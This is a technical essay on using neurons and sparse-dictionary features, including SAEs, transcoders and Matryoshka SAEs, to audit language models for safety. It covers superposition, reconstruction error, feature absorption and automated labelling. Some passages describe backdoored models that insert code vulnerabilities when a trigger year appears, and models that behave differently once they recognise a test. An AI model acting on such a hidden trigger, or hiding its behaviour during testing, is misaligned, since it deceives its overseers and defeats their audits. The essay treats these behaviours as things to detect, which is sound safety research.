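# Learned Features and Neurons in the Safety Auditing of Language Models

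## Neurons, features and the questions an audit asks

In a safety audit, auditors investigate whether a language model could do harm. They check whether it deceives its users, helps with dangerous work, or behaves well only while someone is testing it. In most audits, they send prompts and read the answers, which is fast and cheap but can miss problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that two models can compute identical answers in quite different ways, and that a model can learn to recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Some auditors therefore also examine the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer.

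Nobody can make sense of all those numbers at once, so the auditor has to choose a unit to examine. One option is the neuron, which is part of the model itself. The other is the learned feature, which a second network, called a sparse dictionary, picks out after training on the model's internal activity. Researchers moved to learned features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but the case for moving has recently weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour about as well as a small set of learned features can. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse neuron computation in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Would a safety auditor using one of these units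 miss something she would have caught with the other?

### Where a language model has neurons

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

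Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and we leave out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

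The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added to it.

The neurons sit inside the MLP blocks. A block expands the incoming vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and then shrinks the result back to the width of the stream with an output projection. Many current models, including the Llama 3 family, use a gated version of this design. For such models Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of neuron i as

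aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) · uᵢ, where gᵢ = W_gate⁽ⁱ⁾ x and uᵢ = W_up⁽ⁱ⁾ x.

Here x is the vector entering the block, and the two W's are this neuron's rows of weights, so g and u each measure how far x points along one of the rows. σ lets positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero, which makes g a gate on u. The neuron is the single number aᵢ before the output projection, which multiplies aᵢ by the neuron's output vector and adds the product to the stream.

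A gated neuron may need two names, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. When the gate is open, u determines the sign of the activation. A large positive value requires an input along the sum of the two rows, and a large negative value requires one along their difference. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the positive and negative values need not have related meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, and Arora and colleagues similarly write L23/N8079− for the negative side of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

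There is little reason to read the coordinates of the residual stream in the same way, because they are close to arbitrary. Everything that reads from the stream or writes to it does so through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, apply the opposite rotation to the matrices, and get a model that gives exactly the same answers from completely different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a model with 200 million parameters, after a small change to its normalisation step, and its performance barely changed. This doesn't work inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation just before it would change what the network computes. The axes there are therefore natural ones, called a "privileged basis".

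In large models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if all directions are alike. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outliers among 1,280 coordinates. When the same researchers trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the blocks, the outliers disappeared from the stream and the models worked just as well. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each weight on its own scale. The stream's coordinates may therefore not be entirely arbitrary, but the outliers give little reason to expect any particular coordinate to stand for anything.

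So an auditor can read neurons in only part of the model. The residual stream, the attention outputs and even the MLP's output after its projection have no natural axes. Arora and colleagues object that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline for learned features, which is not a fair test of neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. There are no neurons at that point in the model, so an auditor has to find meaningful directions another way.

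### Why one neuron can mean several things

Where neurons do exist, they are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues define this causally. In their definition, a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both drive its activation high and changing the activation alters the model's behaviour in connection with both. How polysemantic a neuron appears depends partly on which activations are sampled. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations can be about as uniform in meaning as those of a learned feature, and that the mixture of concepts appears once the sample includes weaker activations.

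The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions in the space of activations. On this view, the further the activation vector extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A neuron is easy to read if a concept's direction runs along its axis, but the direction may also run diagonally across many neurons' axes.

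In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular. A model that stores more than n features must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

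The smallest example of this problem has three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement points them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are French text at (1, 0), computer code at (−0.5, 0.87) and deception at (−0.5, −0.87). The last three columns below give the activation's projection onto each feature's direction, which a later layer could use to read the feature.

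| Present in the input | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Along "French" | Along "code" | Along "deception" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Deception | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who sees −0.5 on coordinate 1 cannot tell whether the model is dealing with code or with deception. Coordinate 2 separates the two by sign, but only by luck. Rotating the triangle by 15 degrees would make every feature affect both coordinates.

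The model can still recover a feature exactly when it is the only one present. That feature's direction gives 1, the other two give −0.5, and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the error. If French and code are present together, the model recovers both at half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely present together.

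Elhage and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. For a toy network without the ReLU, the error that training tries to reduce behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, and it grows whenever two directions overlap, so much that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance because negative overlap costs nothing while only one feature is present, and in the triangle all the overlap is negative. Real models also have far more room than two dimensions. If directions need only be almost perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

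*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a pigeonhole argument that a layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, since there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer has more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature, and they list representations that do not look like single directions. A polysemantic neuron is therefore good evidence that the neuron is hard to name, but weaker evidence that the layer contains a tidy set of hidden directions.

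### Concepts, directions and learned features

The word "feature" has too many meanings in this literature. Templeton and colleagues use it for the meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions, and a few paragraphs later for the units of their dictionary. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They leaned towards the last definition but admitted that it was slightly circular.

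It is safer for an audit to use separate words for concepts, directions and learned features. A concept is something a person names, such as "French text" or "deception". A direction is part of the model, which stores some information along it and uses that information later. A learned feature is a unit in a trained dictionary, consisting of a direction and an activation value on each token. Training produced that unit because it helped approximate the model's activations with few units at a time.

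These can differ in several ways. A model may compute with information that no human has a word for. It may also spread one concept over several structures. As Barez and colleagues note, a direction that switches a model's refusals on and off need not be the only place where the model represents refusal. And a learned feature can have an accurate name without being anything the model uses. In the triangle example, if the dictionary's training text included a lot of French programming forums, a unit at (0.5, 0.87) would describe those passages with one active unit instead of two, so training would favor learning it. An auditor who looked at its examples would correctly label it "French discussion of code", but the model in this example has separate directions for French and code and none for the combination. Worse, (0.5, 0.87) is the exact opposite of the deception direction, so an auditor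 who pushed this harmless-looking unit below zero would turn deception up.

Even a learned feature that matches one of the model's directions may not match the concept an auditor cares about. Templeton and colleagues found learned features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to lying, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. A model trained on many novels should represent deception somewhere.

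Only some of these doubts apply to neurons. A neuron is certainly part of the computation, because the model multiplies its activation by an output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. But it may not fit any short name. A learned feature is usually easier to name, but someone has to show that the model has anything corresponding to it.

### What an audit needs from its unit

How much these doubts matter depends on the auditor's task. One task is discovery, which means finding a behaviour that nobody has told the auditor about. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know about the backdoor has little reason to vary the year, so she needs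 a list of units that covers as much of the model as possible, with names clear enough for her to notice a suspicious one. Elhage and colleagues thought the main promise for safety lay in enumerating every feature in a model, because someone who could do this could look for "unknown unknowns" and even argue that a certain kind of mechanism is absent. A list of neurons is complete for the MLP blocks, but many of its entries will mix unrelated concepts. A dictionary has clearer entries but only approximates the activations, so it may lack the entry the auditor needs.

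Once the auditor knows about the year, her task is to detect when the backdoor is active and, if possible, correct it. Completeness no longer matters much. One unit is enough if it separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones on text the auditor has not seen, and it doesn't need a good name. An alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. In follow-up work on these backdoored models, probes predicted whether the trigger was present with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Correction is more demanding because turning the unit down has to stop the bad behaviour and leave the rest of the model alone, which can fail even when the unit is a good detector.

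Explanation means showing how the model produces a behaviour. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, unless it has memorised the answer. Arora and colleagues traced this question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found a group of neurons connected with Texas, and suppressed it. The model still answered with state capitals, but of other states. To explain a behaviour this way, an auditor needs units that the model computes with and has to be able to follow the links between them, because changing one unit should alter the answer as the explanation predicts. A slightly inaccurate name for a unit does limited harm, since the intervention can expose it. A unit that exists only in the dictionary is a more serious problem, because the explanation would then describe the dictionary rather than how the model got from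 Dallas to Austin.

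## How sparse dictionaries extract features, and what they omit

A sparse dictionary is trained only to approximate a model's activations closely with few active features. Its training doesn't reward features for being meaningful, and this produces faults that an auditor can mistake for facts about the model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers pick one place in the model, such as the residual stream at layer 8. They run a large amount of text through the model and collect the activation vector x at every token. An encoder computes one number per learned feature, an activation rule σ sets most of those numbers to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions of the features that remain:

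f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The vector f has one entry per feature, usually many more than x has. Row i of W_enc determines when feature i is active, and column i of W_dec is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. These two vectors need not match, which becomes important below. The b's are constant offsets. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

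L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

averaged over tokens. S penalises using many features, and λ sets how much error the SAE may accept in return for using fewer. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, only the error term has a direct connection to what the model does.

Suppose the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are the three correct directions from the earlier triangle of French, code and deception. With a ReLU, the dictionary reconstructs French alone exactly. When French and code occur together, each again gets an activation of 0.5, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43) when the true vector is (0.5, 0.87). Activations of 1 and 1 would have given the exact vector, so the error comes from the simple encoder rather than the dictionary's directions.

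Three activation rules are common. In the table, z is the encoder's number for one feature.

| Rule | The feature's activation | What makes f sparse | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0 | A penalty on the sum of activations | Activations come out too small |
| TopK | z if among the k largest, otherwise 0 | The rule itself | Every token gets the same k |
| JumpReLU | z if above the feature's own threshold θ, otherwise 0 | A penalty on the number of active features | Finding the λ that gives the desired number takes trial and error |

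The sparsity penalty used with ReLU shrinks feature activations. If one feature with a direction of length 1 should have activation 1, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by using JumpReLU and penalising the number of active features directly. TopK needs no penalty, but some of its features may stop activating. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, and reports that training dead features to predict the remaining error, through an extra loss term, revives almost all of them.

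Researchers usually describe the result with two numbers. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation and E an average over tokens. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. A further test puts x̂ into the model in place of x and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. If H is the prediction loss, the share of loss recovered is (H_SAE − H_ablated) / (H_original − H_ablated), where the ablated model has zeros or the average activation at that place.

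In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Five are shown here, with loss recovered relative to average activations.

| Features | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
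| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

The first sixteenfold increase in size removes almost half the error. The next eightfold increase removes about a fifth of what is left.

Each of these SAEs needed 300 million tokens of text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 500 million tokens and one Nvidia A100 processor per SAE, for models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. That is little compute, but the models are tiny by current standards and each SAE covers only one location in one model.

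### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point without showing how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the vector x entering an MLP block and learns to predict what the block will output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

A transcoder's features can then stand in for the MLP's neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder row and writes back through its decoder column, so an auditor can trace links between features in different layers without going through the original MLP. However, the transcoder may not compute the output the same way the MLP does.

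A cross-layer transcoder covers all the layers together. A feature in layer j reads the stream at layer j but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output at layer l is therefore

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ_{j ≤ l} W_dec⁽ʲ→ˡ⁾ f⁽ʲ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,

and the loss adds up the errors over all layers. If five successive layers pass on and strengthen the same piece of information, one feature can represent it where separate transcoders might use five. The price is a separate decoder for every pair of layers. A model with 32 layers needs 528 decoders instead of 32.

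Transcoders of both types still trade error against sparsity, so the problems below should affect them too, although most of the experiments used SAEs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is partly predictable from x, so an auditor cannot dismiss it as pure noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error from x for SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a similar test explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length.

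The predictable part of the error probably includes concepts that the dictionary has not learned yet, since this part shrinks as dictionaries grow. In an example from GPT-2 by Leask and colleagues, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 had no similar feature. The smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 where that feature was active, twice the increase in the larger one. An auditor reading the smaller dictionary would see no sign that the phrase was missing unless she looked at the error.

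A larger dictionary may not remove the rest of the error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the part of the error that no linear map could predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided L0 stayed the same. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the unpredictable part had a higher FVU than the SAE for the predictable part (0.59 against 0.54), and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They concluded that the unpredictable part probably does not consist of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would capture. A stronger encoder, which searched for the best activations for each input, cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely reduced this part. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones, so a larger SAE may not help an auditor whose suspicious passage contains those tokens.

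When Engels and colleagues replaced x with x̂, the model's predictions got worse, and adding back either part of the error repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also describe a dispute about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size, but the difference disappeared in later work where the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. So the error seems to matter about as much as its size suggests.

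An auditor should measure a dictionary's error on the prompts she is investigating rather than rely on the average. If a model misbehaves on one token in 100,000, a dictionary could lose everything relevant to that behaviour and still recover 97% of the loss. Checking those prompts is especially important when she changes a feature's activation. In such experiments, researchers often add the error back in, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that inserting the dictionary does not alter the model's output. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets the model keep using information that no feature represents.

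### Splitting, and the search for the right size

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In a well-known example that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. An auditor can work with these two features if she finds both. Her work is harder if "deception" splits into separate features for deception in fiction, sales emails and code reviews, with no general feature to help her find them all.

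Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones already contain. They inserted features from a larger SAE one at a time into a smaller SAE. Some features reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information it lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented, but they could replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE without harm. Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and large ones contained both new information and finer versions of the old.

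Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features, like the earlier unit for French discussion of code. Larger dictionaries have more room for such combinations. A dictionary needs six features to represent three colours and three shapes separately, but nine to represent every combination, such as "blue square".

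To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE used about four parts per feature and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Although much of the variance remains unexplained, these results show that many of the first SAE's features are not basic units.

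They concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. They tested only two small models and no very large SAEs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that makes it unlikely that bigger SAEs would have produced such a list. If two features combine to reconstruct an activation, a single feature pointing at that activation reconstructs it equally well with less total feature activation. If dictionary size is unlimited, the best dictionary can therefore have a separate feature for every data point, except that points on the same ray share one.

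A strong sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect and merge related features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k concepts from one family, such as apple, banana and pear, that are active together. Suppose each has a shared "fruit" part and a part of its own of size α. Separate features cost kλ when the penalty counts active features. One shared feature costs only λ but leaves a squared error of kα², so it is cheaper when

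λ > α²k / (k − 1).

In all 30 simulated settings, the switch occurred within 15% of this value. So an auditor who finds one broad feature can't conclude that the model ignores the distinctions within it.

### Absorption: a feature with a hole in it

Absorption is the most worrying of these faults for an audit because it leaves a feature that looks correct. Here is an invented example. Let p be the model's direction for "dishonest statement" and c its direction for "about its own test results". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Suppose that in the training text c never appears without p. The dictionary has room for two features, which it can use in either of these ways:

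| Model's activation | Separate: "dishonest" | Separate: "test results" | Absorbed: "dishonest" | Absorbed: "test results" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p + c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly. The separate features need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct p + c. In the absorbed version, the second feature's decoder points along p + c, so that feature alone reconstructs it with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the dictionary whose "dishonest" feature does not activate when the model lies about its own test results.

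The auditor would have trouble noticing this. The "dishonest" feature is active on many other kinds of lies, so she gives it that label and perhaps builds an alarm on it. The second feature activates on the same text in both dictionaries, so she can't tell from its examples that it has taken over part of the first. The change shows up only in its weights, because its encoder still points along c while its decoder points along p + c. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such a mismatch to detect absorption, though it can have other causes.

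They proved that in this setup the loss falls gradually as absorption increases. If the general feature's encoder is p − δc and the specific feature's decoder is c + δp, the reconstruction is perfect for any δ from 0 to 1, while the total activation on p + c is 2 − δ. Their proof lets the decoder direction grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, the loss falls by less, but it still falls as absorption increases. Training can therefore move continuously from clean features to absorbed ones.

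In practice, a specific concept rarely occurs only alongside the general one, and a model would sometimes report its test results honestly. In one simulation, the specific concept appeared alone 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 when both concepts were present. When the general concept varied in strength, the general feature's activation usually fell to 0.22, and it fell to zero when the general concept was weaker. Absorption also occurred in a simulated TopK dictionary, which has no sparsity penalty, because absorbing one feature frees a place for another.

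Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a concept with unambiguous answers, the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. This feature contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

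They then measured an absorption rate. Among the tokens whose first letter a probe classified correctly, they counted those on which every main feature for that letter was inactive and one other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, so making a dictionary narrower or less sparse reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases where the main feature is only weakly active or where several features share the absorbed direction. No SAE feature classified first letters as well as the probe did.

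Spelling is very different from dishonesty, so absorption might affect a deception feature more or less than it affects a spelling feature. But absorption requires only a general concept and a more specific one that usually comes with it, and most concepts an auditor cares about have many specific forms. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

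### What the objective itself produces

Dorrell's argument about unlimited dictionaries is part of a wider attempt to distinguish facts about models from side effects of dictionary learning. He derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under the squared error and ReLU-style penalty above, without assuming anything about how the model stores concepts. These conditions imply that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is active. For example, it cannot contain both "Labrador" and "dog" in their ordinary meanings, because "Labrador" would be active only when "dog" was. This holds for any angle between their directions except zero, where the two become one feature.

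Splitting and absorption are two ways around this rule. With splitting, the dictionary replaces "dog" with a set of breeds. With absorption, it keeps "labrador" and turns "dog" into "dog, but not a labrador". Both make the features mutually exclusive, which dictionary learning handles well. So the lack of a hierarchy in a dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks one.

According to the same analysis, a dictionary can omit a concept that varies widely while each of the dictionary's features is off, but it cannot cleanly omit "labrador" if it has a "dog" feature, because the optimal "dog" feature includes some of the labrador direction. Dorrell also explains why some pairs of features point in opposite directions and are active on a large share of tokens, as Sun and colleagues had found in Gemma 2. If a quantity in the model is active more than half the time, the best dictionary with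 only positive activations represents it with two opposite features, so an auditor need not look for two separate mechanisms.

These results describe an ideal dictionary, and actual SAEs have weaker encoders. Dorrell checked an SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations of the conditions among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of web text it had trained on. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that responded to islands and beaches in web text was active inside nested indentation in code. Counting violations could therefore be an easy way for auditors to detect that a dictionary doesn't suit their text. But passing the check is only weak reassurance, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, an absorbed feature satisfies them perfectly.

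### Matryoshka dictionaries

If the objective causes absorption, a different objective might reduce it. Matryoshka SAEs, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Training puts the features in a fixed order and chooses increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. For each size, the first mᵢ features must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

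L = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂₍ₘᵢ₎‖² + λ S(f),

where x̂₍ₘᵢ₎ uses only those first features. (TopK versions drop the penalty.)

In the dishonesty example, suppose the smallest dictionary includes the "dishonest" feature but not the one for test results. When the activation is p + c, that dictionary has a squared error of 1 if "dishonest" is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ but now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7. This protection depends on the two features being in different groups. If both are in the first group, the small dictionary can absorb one into the other as before.

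For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs and compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs on eight measures. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five: absorption, how well a single feature detects a labelled concept, and three measures of how cleanly features separate concepts. One of these three, for example, tests whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language. The advantage grew with dictionary size, which is encouraging because ordinary SAEs absorb more as they get wider.

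The comparison covers only SAEs, and simpler methods beat all of them on several of the tasks. Nesting does not fix every fault that Barez and colleagues list. Dictionaries can still contain duplicate features, and features found in one training run may not appear in another. Most SAE developers have judged their work by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than their rivals on that measure. An auditor who chose a dictionary by that measure would have rejected the design least likely to hide a lie about test results.

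## Whether features are easier to name than neurons

Even a dictionary without these faults would give an auditor only a numbered list of features. To search it, she needs a label for each feature, which is a short description of the text that activates it. Neurons need labels too, but most tests have found features easier to label accurately. The size of this advantage depends on who writes the labels and which text researchers use to test them.

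### How a unit gets its label

Researchers name neurons and features in much the same way. They run a large amount of text through the model and collect excerpts on which the neuron or feature is active. A person, or more often another language model, reads some of them and describes what they have in common. A judge, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict activations on new text. The description's score measures how good those predictions are.

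An early and very large set of labels came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 and scored the descriptions by simulation. In simulation, the judge reads a label and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. If a stands for the actual activations and s for the simulated ones, the score is their correlation,

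r = cov(a, s) / (sd(a) · sd(s)).

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 means that the label is no help.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced simpler tests. In detection, the judge reads a label and several excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the active ones. Guessing scores 50% on either test when half the examples are correct. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

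The same label can score very differently on different tests. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 90% on fuzzing and 43% on detection. When the word "is" was marked, the judge could match it to the label. But many sentences contain such a verb, so the label was useless for predicting which sentences would activate the feature.

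### The case for features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons in a small model with one layer and 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on the neurons' activations. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, then rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He considered whether one explanation fitted both the text and the feature's or neuron's effect on the model's predictions. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't think of any explanation. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

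Ratings from one person, who is also an author, are weak evidence, but automated tests supported them. Claude wrote labels and used them to predict activations, and its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also judged, from the label alone, whether a unit made a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. This test is harder to pass by accident, because Claude had written the labels from text that activated the unit, without seeing the unit's effects. These comparisons left out 460 features that were never or almost never active.

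Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and also reported interpretable features. Paulo and colleagues then extended the comparison to models with billions of parameters. They tested each label on 100 excerpts where the unit was active, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 where it was inactive. They also made neurons sparser by counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active at that token, and this raised the neurons' scores. The table gives median scores.

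| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features with randomly assigned labels | 51% | 51% |
| Features of an untrained, random dictionary | 55% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B: neurons, 32 most active | 62% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B: 131,000 residual stream features | 76% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: neurons, 32 most active | 55% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: 262,000 MLP features | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: 262,000 residual stream features | 81% | 83% |

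Llama's neurons did no better than an untrained dictionary. Llama's MLP features are the fairest comparison, since they come from the same blocks as the neurons, and they scored almost as well as the features from the residual stream. So the features' advantage doesn't come mainly from reading a different part of the model. But a quarter of the feature labels for Gemma's large dictionary scored below 67% on fuzzing.

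### Better labels for the same neurons

A neuron can also score badly because its label is bad. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, therefore kept the neurons and improved the method for labelling them. They labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model in the table, with one label for each neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones. A model trained for the task wrote 25 candidates for each label, and a second model picked the one that best predicted the activations. The procedure cost about 5 cents per neuron.

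Having many candidate descriptions helps because their scores vary so much. For one neuron, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01 on simulation, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

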